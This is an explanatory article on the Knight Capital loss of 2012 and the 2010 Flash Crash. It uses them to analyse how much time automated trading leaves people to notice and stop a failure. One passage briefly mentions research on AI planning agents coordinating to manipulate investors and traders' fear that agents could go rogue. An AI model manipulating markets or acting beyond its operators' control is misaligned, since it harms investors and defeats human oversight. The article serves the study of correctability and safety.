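# Knight Capital and the flash crashes: how much time automated markets left for correction

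## How automated markets trade and how much time a failure leaves

In algorithmic trading, computer programs set the price, size and timing of orders in financial markets, often without a person approving each order. Such programs took part in three market accidents. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share-index futures fell more than 5% in under five minutes. On 1 August 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about forty-five minutes of trading. On 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading. The 2010 and 2016 events were flash crashes, which are very large price moves that happen within seconds or minutes, mostly reverse soon after, and have no news to explain them.

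None of the programs had aims beyond its instructions. The three events are therefore useful evidence in AI safety on whether software with no aims of its own can still do harm faster than people can stop it. Such a program will not resist when its owner switches it off, but the owner first has to notice the problem and work out what to switch off, and a market can move a long way in the meantime.

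### Order books and the firms that trade in them

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through an order book, according to Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*. The order book is the list of unexecuted buy and sell orders at each price. An invented one, for a single share, might look like this:

| Price | Shares that buyers want | Shares that sellers offer |
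|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | | 200 |
| $10.02 | | 100 |
| $10.00 | 100 | |
| $9.99 | 200 | |
| $9.95 | 300 | |
| $9.80 | 400 | |

The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, here $10.00. The lowest price any seller will accept is the ask, here $10.02. No seller would accept $9.97, so a new order to buy at that price would join the list. An order for immediate sale trades with the buy orders already on the list, starting with the highest price. At most exchanges, the oldest order trades first when prices are equal.

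Suppose an investor sells 500 shares at once. The first 100 sell at $10.00, the next 200 at $9.99 and the last 200 at $9.95. The bid has fallen from $10.00 to $9.95, although nobody has learned anything new about the company. With ten times as many shares at each price, the same sale would have left the bid at $10.00. Traders would say the second market has more liquidity, which is the ability to buy or sell a given amount quickly without moving the price much. Gould and colleagues cite the economist Albert Kyle, who divided liquidity into tightness (how little it costs to buy and sell back quickly), depth (how large an order it takes to move the price) and resiliency (how fast the price recovers from a shock that carried no information). A flash crash occurs when depth fails, and the rebound depends on resiliency.

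Much of the depth comes from market makers, traders who offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. They risk holding something that is losing value, or trading with someone who knows more than they do. High-frequency traders are firms whose computers trade very often, hold positions briefly and react in fractions of a second, and many of them do similar work. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues identified both groups in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). They looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding little, and labelled the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. In the three days before the Flash Crash, the high-frequency group accounted for about 34% of E-mini trading volume.

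That share of volume overstates how much selling these firms can absorb. Over the four days of the study, including the day of the crash, the high-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. A single sell order on 6 May was for 75,000 contracts. Once such firms approach their limits, they buy more only at a much lower price, and some start to sell.

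### Stop-loss orders and execution algorithms

Investors use stop-loss orders to limit losses. Once the price falls to a set level, a stop-loss order becomes a market order, which guarantees a sale but no particular price, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's guide *Types of Orders*.

In the invented book, suppose another investor has left a stop-loss order for 300 shares at $9.95. The 500-share sale has just produced a trade at that price, which triggers the order. It sells 100 shares to the remaining buyers at $9.95 and the other 200 at $9.80. This sale is smaller than the first but moves the bid three times as far, because the first used up the orders nearest the old price. The trade at $9.80 would then trigger any stop-loss order waiting at that price. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, compared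 the process to falling dominoes in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* (2010).

Large investors try to avoid the first seller's mistake by using an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to the market according to set rules. The whole order is called the parent order, and the small ones are child orders. In an example from the Bank for International Settlements report *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a parent order of $100 million becomes 100 child orders of $1 million each. In *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, Beason and Wahal (2020) studied four such programs that 961 institutions used for US shares between 2012 and 2016. The average parent order was for $287,000 and ran for 84 minutes. Some 2.3 million parent orders produced more than 300 million child orders, or about 130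 each.

Splitting an order reduces its effect on the price but doesn't remove it. Beason and Wahal found that even child orders that only waited in the book moved quoted prices by 0.84 basis points (hundredths of a percent) within ten seconds. Selling slowly also risks the price falling for other reasons before the order is complete. The customer chooses the compromise. Gensler described that choice as a few clicks on a menu, with settings such as how long the order should take or the largest share of market volume it may make up.

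A volume rule can make a program sell more as the price falls. Suppose the rule is to sell a tenth of the shares traded in the previous minute. If the market trades 10,000 shares, the program sells 1,000. If frightened holders then trade 100,000, the program sells 10,000 into a falling price. The rule is based on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. Usually it does, but as Gensler told the senators, volume can also be high because many orders are executing at falling prices. Unless the customer sets a minimum price, a program following a pure volume rule sells regardless of price.

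### What "without persistent goals" means

Software without persistent goals is a program that applies fixed rules to current inputs and neither plans towards an outcome nor acts to keep itself running. A stop-loss order fits this definition. An execution algorithm is a harder case because it has a target, keeps count of what remains to be sold and, in more recent versions, adjusts to market conditions. The owner's goal is profit. Beason and Wahal write that the "common goal" of the programs they studied is to trade the desired quantity as cheaply as possible.

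One could fairly call completing the order an execution algorithm's goal. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, notes that some people reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that learn, while others apply it to complex rule-based systems whose behaviour looks goal-directed, and that no clear boundary separates the categories. For correction, it is enough that a rule-following execution algorithm does not search among possible courses of action for one that completes the order, so it cannot arrive at one in which nobody can cancel the order. If the user cancels, the selling stops. The BIS report describes "kill switches" that halt an execution at once when something malfunctions, and such a program has no mechanism for blocking them.

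The term "algorithmic trading" can cover different kinds of software. European Union law defines it as any trading where an algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), so a planning system and a stop-loss program could both qualify. Researchers are now studying planning systems, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents work by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who follow price trends. Traders who spoke to St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, did not expect AI agents to replace them soon, partly because an agent might go rogue. The software involved in the 2010, 2012 and 2016 events was simpler, and evidence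 about it applies only partly to planning systems.

### The recovery window

The recovery window is the time from the start of a failure until its damage can no longer be prevented or undone. Response time is the time people or safeguards take to notice a failure, find its source, decide what to do and act.

Engineers already design cars around a similar quantity, which the standard ISO 26262 calls the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. A vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. Scharre's account of weapons also considers how much damage a failing system can do, which depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it.

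The simplest way to put the two ideas together is to assume that damage grows at a steady rate *r* and becomes irreversible at an amount *D*. Then

recovery window = *D* / *r*

and correction succeeds only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < *D* / *r*.

If a hypothetical firm's faulty program loses $2 million a minute, and the firm cannot survive a loss of $60 million, its staff have 30 minutes to stop the program. If they need 5 minutes to notice the fault, 12 to find its source, 4 to decide what to do and 2 to act, they finish in 23 minutes and the firm survives, but it has lost $46 million. Keeping the loss small enough for the firm to survive is a fairly low bar for success.

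Now let the rate itself rise. Volume rules and chains of stop-loss orders can both have this effect, and so can several copies of one program failing together, a danger that Scharre raises for weapons that share a software flaw. If the loss starts at $2 million a minute and the rate doubles every 5 minutes, the firm reaches $60 million after about 12 minutes. The staff are just as quick as before, but at minute 12 they are still looking for the source, and by minute 23 the loss would be about $335 million. For a rate that grows exponentially, with growth constant *k*, the window becomes

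(1/*k*) × ln(1 + *kD*/*r*),

where *r* is the starting rate. The logarithm has an unpleasant consequence for anyone who relies on large reserves. At a steady rate, doubling the firm's capacity for loss to $120 million doubles the window, from 30 minutes to 60. When the rate doubles every 5 minutes, the same extra money lengthens the window from about 12 minutes to about 16.

The rate can also fall, or the total damage can have a limit. Scharre lists magazine size among the limits on the harm a weapon can do, and an execution algorithm has a similar limit because it stops when the parent order is complete. If the greatest possible damage is smaller than *D*, the window never closes. Exchanges can also interrupt the damage with a trading pause, a short automatic halt in which traders can enter or cancel orders but no trades happen. According to Gensler, CME's system pauses trading for five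 to ten seconds when a series of stop-loss orders threatens to set off a cascade. The pause works before anyone has diagnosed the problem, and it holds *r* at zero in that market for a few seconds, which people may or may not use well.

Human supervision alone does not guarantee that a failure can be corrected in time. Scharre distinguishes systems that wait for a person's approval at each step from systems that continue unless a person intervenes. Much automated trading is of the second kind. The supervisor may need time to realize that something is wrong, and Scharre argues that the power to intervene can be an illusion when the system acts much faster than its supervisor.

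*D* is the weakest part of the formula. Jones and colleagues report that car makers can record exactly when a fault began but judge subjectively when the hazardous event starts. Markets have the same difficulty, and the starting point depends on whose damage is measured, because a firm can run out of capital while the market as a whole is hardly disturbed.

### Three things that people call recovery

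Suppose buyers return to the invented order book and the bid is back at $10.00 ten minutes later. The recovery in price does not reverse the trades made during the fall. The investor whose stop-loss order sold 300 shares on the way down has $45 less than those shares would now fetch, and the buyers of those shares are $45 better off.

The investor's loss has to be corrected separately, either by the exchange cancelling the trades or by someone paying compensation. Either may happen long after the price has settled, or not at all. The time for correcting this investor's loss lasts only as long as one of these remedies remains possible.

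Finding the fault usually takes longer than the price takes to recover. On 6 May 2010 the E-mini was back near its earlier level by 3:08 p.m., just over half an hour after the large sell order began, according to the official account that Kirilenko and colleagues quote. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the fuller ones to 30 September, so a price can recover months before there is an agreed explanation. A firm may also find its fault within the hour and still be ruined by trades that nobody will cancel.

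## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012: forty-five minutes of unwanted orders

Knight Capital came close to that kind of ruin. The firm, based in Jersey City, was a market maker that also handled share orders for retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade. In 2011 and 2012 it accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its accident is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court has tested them, but newspaper reports from the week of the accident agree with the order on the main points.

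Between 9:30 a.m., when the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened, and about 10:15, Knight's computers sent millions of child orders to fill 212 small customer orders. These resulted in more than 4 million executions, for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. It was short about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

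The SEC's order against Knight lists 4 million executions, or completed trades, and puts the number of child orders only in the "millions". In its press release, the SEC (2013) instead gave 4 million as the number of orders, and City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) repeated this.

### How the fault arose

The unwanted orders came from SMARS, Knight's automated router. Other parts of Knight's trading platform passed parent orders to SMARS, which sent one or more child orders to exchanges depending on the liquidity available. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on the servers, where an order could still activate it.

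Power Peg originally had a counter that added up executions and stopped the program when a customer's order was filled. For an order of 300 shares, the program might send child orders for 100 shares each and stop once 300 had been executed. In 2005 Knight wanted to use the counter for another application, so it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. Without a working count, Power Peg would now keep buying after the 300th share. Knight did not retest it after the change, and the fault went unnoticed for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

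The NYSE planned to open its Retail Liquidity Program on 1 August 2012. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), the exchange hoped the program would win back small investors' orders from firms such as Knight. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part, and intended this code to replace Power Peg. The programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. Setting it to "yes" had once activated Power Peg and would now activate the new code.

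On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code on SMARS's eight servers, a few at a time over successive days. A technician failed to copy the code to one of them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and no one did. The eighth server still had Power Peg, without its counter, and the flag still had its old meaning there.

On 1 August, orders carrying the flag began to arrive. Seven servers processed them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders in rapid sequence for every parent order it received, however many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. The size of the parent order usually limits the damage an execution algorithm can do, but Knight had unknowingly removed that limit in 2005. On average,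 each of the 212 customer orders led to nearly 19,000 executions totalling about 1.9 million shares.

The SEC concluded that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter, and that a simple second check in 2012 could have found the missed server and prevented the accident. A new flag would probably also have prevented it, since no order would then have activated Power Peg.

### How fast the position and the loss grew

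Four million executions in forty-five minutes works out at about 1,500 a second, with an average of about 100 shares each. That average fits a remark quoted in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*. In the first hour of trading, Stephen Massocca of the brokerage Wedbush Morgan told Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak that stocks were trading millions of shares, "100 shares at a time".

The unwanted purchases and short sales totaled $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million per second. Knight recorded them in an internal account called the 33 Account, which had a gross position limit of $2 million. At the average pace, the account would have passed its limit in about eight-tenths of a second. The actual pace varied because only one server was at fault at first and more were later, but even at a tenth of the average pace, the account would have passed its limit in about eight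 seconds. By 10:15 the position was more than 3,000 times the limit.

Knight lost money because it traded at bad prices. The size of its position doesn't explain the loss by itself, since its purchases and short sales nearly balanced and a 1% move in the whole market would have cost it only about $3.5 million. Eric Hunsader of Nanex, a firm that analyses market data, described one way this happened in an analysis that Martens (2012) quoted. In many stocks, trades alternated between buying at the higher quoted price and selling at the lower one. In the energy company Exelon, each pair of trades lost about 15 cents a share, and there were about 40 pairs a second. If each trade was for 100 shares, the loss was $36,000 a minute in that stock alone. The SEC did not discuss this pattern in its order. Knight had 212 customer orders in 154 stocks, so some stocks had more than one. A buy order and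 a sell order running without limit in the same stock would produce the alternation that Hunsader saw.

Knight also moved prices against itself. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, found that stocks Knight bought heavily rose by about 4% during the accident and stocks it shorted heavily fell by about 4%. If Knight had acquired all $6.65 billion of its positions at prices 4% worse than normal and then closed them out at normal prices, the loss would have been about $266 million, more than half of Knight's actual total. This is a rough estimate, because the 4% applies to the stocks with large positions and Knight made its early trades before prices had moved far.

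The figure of about $10 million a minute comes from dividing $460 million by 45 minutes. This average is misleading if read as the rate at which Knight lost money that morning. Knight still held the positions at 10:15, and part of the loss came afterwards, when it had to sell the shares it owned and buy back those it had sold short. Stopping ten minutes earlier would have left it with a smaller position to unwind, at less distorted prices, but the average does not establish that this would have saved $100 million. The damage rate *r* in the formula for the recovery window is therefore hard to measure even for an accident this well documented.

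### What Knight's staff saw and did

The first sign of trouble came before the market opened at 9:30. Some of the orders eligible for the new NYSE scheme were for pre-market trading, and from about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent a group of Knight staff e-mails that referred to SMARS and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

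The 97 e-mails named the faulty function, Power Peg, almost an hour and a half before it did any damage, and the SEC described them as a potential opportunity to find and fix the problem. The recipients had some excuse for missing it. They would have needed to know what Power Peg was, nine years after Knight had stopped using it, and a message that an obsolete function was disabled might well have seemed reassuring. The failure to consult the e-mails later is harder to excuse, because after 9:30 the staff were searching for the source of the unwanted orders and nobody used the messages to diagnose it.

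People inside and outside Knight noticed the accident within minutes of the open. Senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. Hunsader told Martens that Nanex's monitoring software raised alarms on hundreds of stocks as soon as trading began. The NYSE noticed the excessive volume and contacted Knight within minutes of the open, according to the trade publication Advanced Trading, which took this from The New York Times. These reports are not precise enough to establish who noticed first.

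The information available to Knight's staff was little help. The 33 Account temporarily held several types of position from different sources, including executions that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any customer's order, so the staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from. PMON, their main tool for monitoring risk, showed positions only after the trades had taken place. It did not show limits, so the person watching had to know that the 33 Account was supposed to stay below $2 million. It gave no automatic warnings about the firm's exposure, and when trading was heavy it fell behind and its reports became inaccurate.

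More seriously, Knight had not connected the $2 million limit to anything that could stop an order, so SMARS could keep trading no matter how far the account exceeded it. At the average pace, even an automatic limit of $100 million would have halted the router after about 41 seconds. One of $1 billion would have halted it in less than seven minutes, when it had built up about 15% of the eventual position. A hard stop at $2 million might have interrupted legitimate business on any busy morning, because the account's contents were so mixed. But Knight already used automatic stops elsewhere. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when their profits and losses went outside set limits.

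The firm did have some price controls. SMARS limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the best price in the market when the order arrived. That cap could not catch a stream of duplicate orders in a stock whose price moved by less than 9.5%, and it did not apply to orders that, like the 212, arrived before the open for the opening auction.

Knight had no automatic stop, so it depended on its technology team, which tried to find and repair the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. At some point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The trouble had begun on the first morning the new software was in use, and going back to the previous version is an ordinary response to a bad update, but the previous version contained Power Peg. When further parent orders reached SMARS with the flag set to "yes", they activated the old function on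 those seven servers too, so the fault now affected all eight.

The repair failed because the staff acted on a wrong diagnosis. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders without any diagnosis, but Knight would have had to turn away customers on the opening morning of a new scheme. SMARS alone generally accounted for 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. A technician who had to weigh that lost business against a loss of unknown size, using a screen that lagged, would naturally want to find the bug first. Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and the SEC wrote that the firm needed clear guidance for its technology personnel on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

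Knight itself stopped the orders. Fortune reported the next day that the firm had disabled the faulty algorithm by 10:15, which agrees with the SEC's 45 minutes. The SEC order does not describe this last step and gives no clock times for anything the staff did after 9:30, so it is unclear how much of the 45 minutes went to diagnosis, to the failed repair and to the decision to stop. Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) adds that Knight had to shut down its systems for part of the day. The staff may have found the eighth server, or they may have given up looking and switched everything off. Either way, Power Peg could not keep running once somebody disabled it, and the delay came entirely from the people and procedures around it.

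### What the exchange did

Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak described worried traders at Knight's booth on the NYSE trading floor taking phone calls and answering questions from exchange officials. Many people on the floor already knew the strange trades were coming from Knight. The officials reviewed trades, but the orders kept coming until Knight stopped them.

Automatic trading pauses halted only five of the 154 stocks: CoreLogic, China Cord Blood, Kronos Worldwide, Trinity Industries and Molycorp. Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, credited the pauses with helping to limit the accident's impact, in a statement quoted by the law firm CMS (2012). Duncan Niederauer, chief executive of the exchange's owner, went further and said that its systems had helped reduce Knight's losses, according to Business Recorder's *NYSE net income down* (2012). They may both be right about the five stocks. But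 a pause of this type responds to a large price change in one stock, and Knight's trouble was an enormous number of trades spread over many. In most of the stocks, the price never moved far enough for anyone outside the firm to consider halting trading.

The SEC counted 37 stocks whose price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, reached $14.76. Harley-Davidson fell 12%, from $43.23 to $37.84 (Rexrode, 2012, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*). The market as a whole hardly reacted, and the S&P 500 ended the day down 0.3%.

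The NYSE reviewed trades in 148 stocks and decided to cancel some of them in six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). The exchange's notice, which WGBH (2012) reproduced, covered trades between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices at least 30% above or below the day's opening price. Mondo Visione listed a cut-off of $4.68 for Wizzard, which implies an opening price of $3.60. The exchange therefore cancelled sales of Wizzard shares at $14 but let sales at $4.60, about 28% above the opening price, stand. All trades in the other stocks, including Harley-Davidson, also stood.

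Only cancelling the trades could have undone Knight's loss without new money. Over the following weekend the firm asked the SEC to let it cancel more of them, and the SEC refused, according to an Associated Press report in the Lincoln Daily News. Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, said he respected the decision but would have liked more flexibility, because "by any definition this was an error". He had a point, since nobody thought Knight had intended the trades. But cancelling them would have moved part of Knight's loss onto the other parties, who had traded in good faith and might since have sold the shares to someone else. The SEC had also tightened its policy on erroneous trades after the Flash Crash of 2010, and Schapiro argued that clear rules on which trades could be broken had given the market certainty.

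### Rescue and merger

Knight's shares closed at $10.33 the day before the accident, $6.94 on the day of the accident and $2.58 the day after. Martens put the first day's fall at $330 million of market value. That was about a third of the company's value, so investors had valued Knight at about $1 billion the night before. The trading loss was nearly half that amount.

Knight also lost customers. It had told clients on Wednesday morning to send their orders elsewhere, and on Thursday E-Trade and Vanguard said they were not routing trades through the firm for the time being. TD Ameritrade ran tests before sending any. A market maker makes its money from customers' orders, so Knight could have failed within days even if it had found the cash to cover its losses. Joyce, who had returned to work on Wednesday, the day after knee surgery, said on television that the firm understood the issues,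 but the public learned very little about them. Later in August, WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* contained little from Joyce beyond his description of the fault as "a big bug".

On Monday 6 August, three trading days after the accident, Jefferies, Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel and TD Ameritrade rescued Knight by investing $400 million. They received stock convertible into 73% of the company, at an effective price of $1.50 a share. A listed company must normally ask its shareholders before selling so much of itself, but the NYSE let Knight skip the vote after the firm said that its financial viability was at stake. E-Trade resumed sending orders to Knight the same day.

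Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million. In October it raised the figure to $461.1 million and took a further charge of $143 million for its weaker brand and competitive position, according to Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*. Excluding these and other one-time items, it earned a penny a share for the quarter. Trading on Knight Match, a system that high-frequency traders favoured, fell 44% in August from the month before, even leaving out the day of the accident.

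In November Getco, a Chicago trading firm that had joined the rescue, offered to buy Knight for cash and stock worth $3.50 a share. Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital jumps on Getco buyout offer* that this was 41% above the price before news of a possible sale came out. It was still only about a third of the price the day before the accident. The two firms combined on 1 July 2013 as KCG Holdings. Joyce resigned two days later, according to *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

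Knight therefore corrected its failure in time for its customers, who had a working broker again within a week, but not for the people who owned the company on 31 July, who lost control of it and most of their investment.

The SEC noted that Knight's trades gave some other market participants worse prices than they would otherwise have received and gave others better ones. Bogousslavsky and colleagues found that institutions' trading costs stayed higher for more than a week, although prices returned to normal after a day.

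### The market access rule and the missed warning

The SEC brought its case under the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010 and which began to apply to brokers in July 2011. The rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must have controls designed to block erroneous orders, including duplicates, and orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit. They must also document these controls and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

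PMON only showed staff what Knight had already bought and sold, so it could not satisfy a rule about blocking orders before they entered the market. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control at the last point before orders left the firm, such as a comparison between the orders entering SMARS and those leaving it. That comparison would have been simple to make on 1 August, when 212 orders entered and millions left. Because the router had sold shares that Knight neither owned nor had arranged to borrow, the firm also broke two short-selling rules.

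Before the market access rule took effect, Knight's compliance department discussed it with business and technology staff, and together they concluded that the firm complied. The SEC found that they had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. That kind of check can't reveal missing controls. Neither this assessment nor the later reviews considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The written description of the controls was still incomplete in the summer of 2012. In March of that year, Joyce had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, although the rule required him to certify that the controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed.

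Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. It used test data one weekend to rehearse its recovery from a disaster, and when trading began on Monday, one of its market-making desks was still using that data to generate price quotes. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million, about a sixtieth of what it would lose in August 2012. Knight responded by limiting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a post-rehearsal checklist. These were sensible repairs to that system, but the SEC criticized Knight for not also considering whether it could prevent erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause.

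On 16 October 2013 Knight's successor agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. During the accident, Knight had lost that much about every seventy seconds on average. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, told brokers to ask, for each component of their systems, what would happen if it malfunctioned, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The settlement also required the firm to hire an independent consultant, whose review had to cover how the firm installed new code, how its staff responded to incidents, and whether its capital limits automatically blocked orders before they reached the market.

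## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 in stock index futures

Knight Capital had nothing that could automatically stop an order between its router and the market. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange did have an automatic stop on 6 May 2010, and it halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds when the price was falling fastest. Within seconds of trading resuming, the price began to rise. Nobody knew at that point what had caused the fall, and economists were still publishing rival explanations nine years later. (The times below are Eastern. CME's own documents use Central time, which is an hour earlier.)

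### A sale without a price limit

An E-mini contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, which came to about $55,000 that afternoon. Its price moves in ticks of 0.25 index points. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that traders had been nervous all day, largely because of worsening economic news from Europe.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began using an execution algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. CME refused any single order for more than 2,000 E-mini contracts to guard against typing errors, but a program that splits a sale into small orders stays well below that limit.

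Kirilenko and colleagues quote the joint report by CFTC and SEC staff on how the program set its pace. It aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price and however long that took:

contracts sold in minute *t* = 0.09 × contracts traded in minute *t* − 1.

On the three previous days, about 5,900 contracts changed hands in an average minute. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken two hours and twenty minutes to complete the order. It ran for only 19 minutes, until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Volume had risen enormously, and the program sold faster as volume rose.

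### How resale speeds up a volume rule

Some of that volume came from high-frequency traders passing contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the market's volume, yet their combined position changed by only about 200 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues call this the "hot potato" effect.

The program's rule did not distinguish resales from other trading. Suppose, as an invented case, that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times before it reaches someone who keeps it. If *V*(*t*) is the total volume in minute *t*, then

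*V*(*t*) = 10,000 + *m* × 0.09 × *V*(*t* − 1).

For small values of *m*, volume settles at 10,000 / (1 − 0.09*m*).

| Times each contract changes hands (*m*) | Volume per minute once it settles | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | never settles | keep rising |

When *m* exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11, each minute's selling produces more volume than the previous minute's did, and the program sells faster and faster until it has sold everything. The other investors trade the same amount in the last row as in the first.

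The real market was more complicated, because the fast traders were also trading among themselves contracts that other people had sold. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle wrote only that the effect sped up the sale and "probably" increased its temporary impact on the price. The 14 seconds of heaviest resale can't explain much of the fall. They ended a second before the pause, and the program based its selling on volume over the previous minute, so most of the selling they prompted must have come after trading resumed.

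The program's trading record fits this. It sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 between the pause and 2:51, at roughly 7,000 a minute, while the price was rising.

### Who bought the contracts

The CFTC gave Kirilenko and colleagues a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, showing the accounts on both sides, the time to the nearest second, and which side had accepted the other's price. Besides the high-frequency traders and market makers, the researchers identified "fundamental" sellers and buyers, whose net sales or purchases over the day were at least 15% of their trading volume. They called most of the remaining larger accounts opportunistic traders.

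Many of the opportunistic traders were probably arbitrageurs, who buy something where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is more expensive. On 6 May, arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This supported the futures price by passing some of the selling on to the stock market.

The figures in Kirilenko and colleagues' 2014 version give the following balance for the 13 minutes of the fall:

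| Group | Net contracts bought (+) or sold (−), 2:32 to 2:45:28 |
|---|---|
| Fundamental sellers | −83,599 |
| Fundamental buyers | +49,665 |
| Opportunistic traders | +31,446 |
| High-frequency traders, market makers and small traders (the remainder) | +2,488 |

High-frequency traders and market makers absorbed very little of the imbalance and together never held more than 6,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders bought about 3,000 in the first ten minutes of the fall, then sold about 2,000 shortly before the pause, accepting whatever price buyers offered. The market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause.

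The researchers tested whether either group had changed its behavior by comparing its holdings, second by second, with price changes in the same second and the previous twenty. On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by a tick than in a second when it stayed the same. Market makers instead sold about 14 more. During the fall on 6 May, this relationship changed for market makers but showed no significant change for high-frequency traders.

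High-frequency traders usually gained from a price move because they traded before others did. Kirilenko and colleagues give the example of a market where buyers want only 100 more contracts at 1,000.00. A fast firm sells to those buyers and immediately bids for 100 contracts at 999.75. If others keep selling, the firm buys back a tick lower and makes $1,250. On 3 to 5 May, high-frequency traders did about 55% of the aggressive selling in the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a tick, but only 15% in the first 100 contracts after the drop.

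On a quiet day this brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds. In a market that is already falling, the extra sales push the price down further and make it riskier for slower firms to keep buying. In 2014 the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it. The version that Kirilenko and colleagues published in 2017 gives more emphasis to the finding that the traders' pattern stayed the same. This finding is more interesting for a study of rule-following software, because the fast traders' programs could make the crash worse without malfunctioning or doing anything unusual.

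The study's data covered only completed trades, so they could not show who had withdrawn orders. Kirilenko had worked for the CFTC, and the official report drew on an early version of the analysis, so the study and the report do not independently confirm each other. Other researchers are unlikely ever to check the results, because the trading records are confidential and the CFTC later ended academic access to them.

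### The last half second

The steepest part of the fall began at about 2:42. Over the next three and a half minutes the E-mini lost nearly 5%, according to Aldrich and colleagues. By 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day.

Six weeks later, CME's chief executive, Craig Donohue, reconstructed the end of the fall for a regulatory committee. According to *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010), the price was just under 1,070 at 2:45:27. Several sellers then pushed it down to 1,062, which triggered a stop-loss order for 150 contracts. That order pushed the price to 1,060.25 and triggered others, which pushed it to 1,059. At 1,059, another stop-loss order for 150 contracts pushed the price to 1,056.

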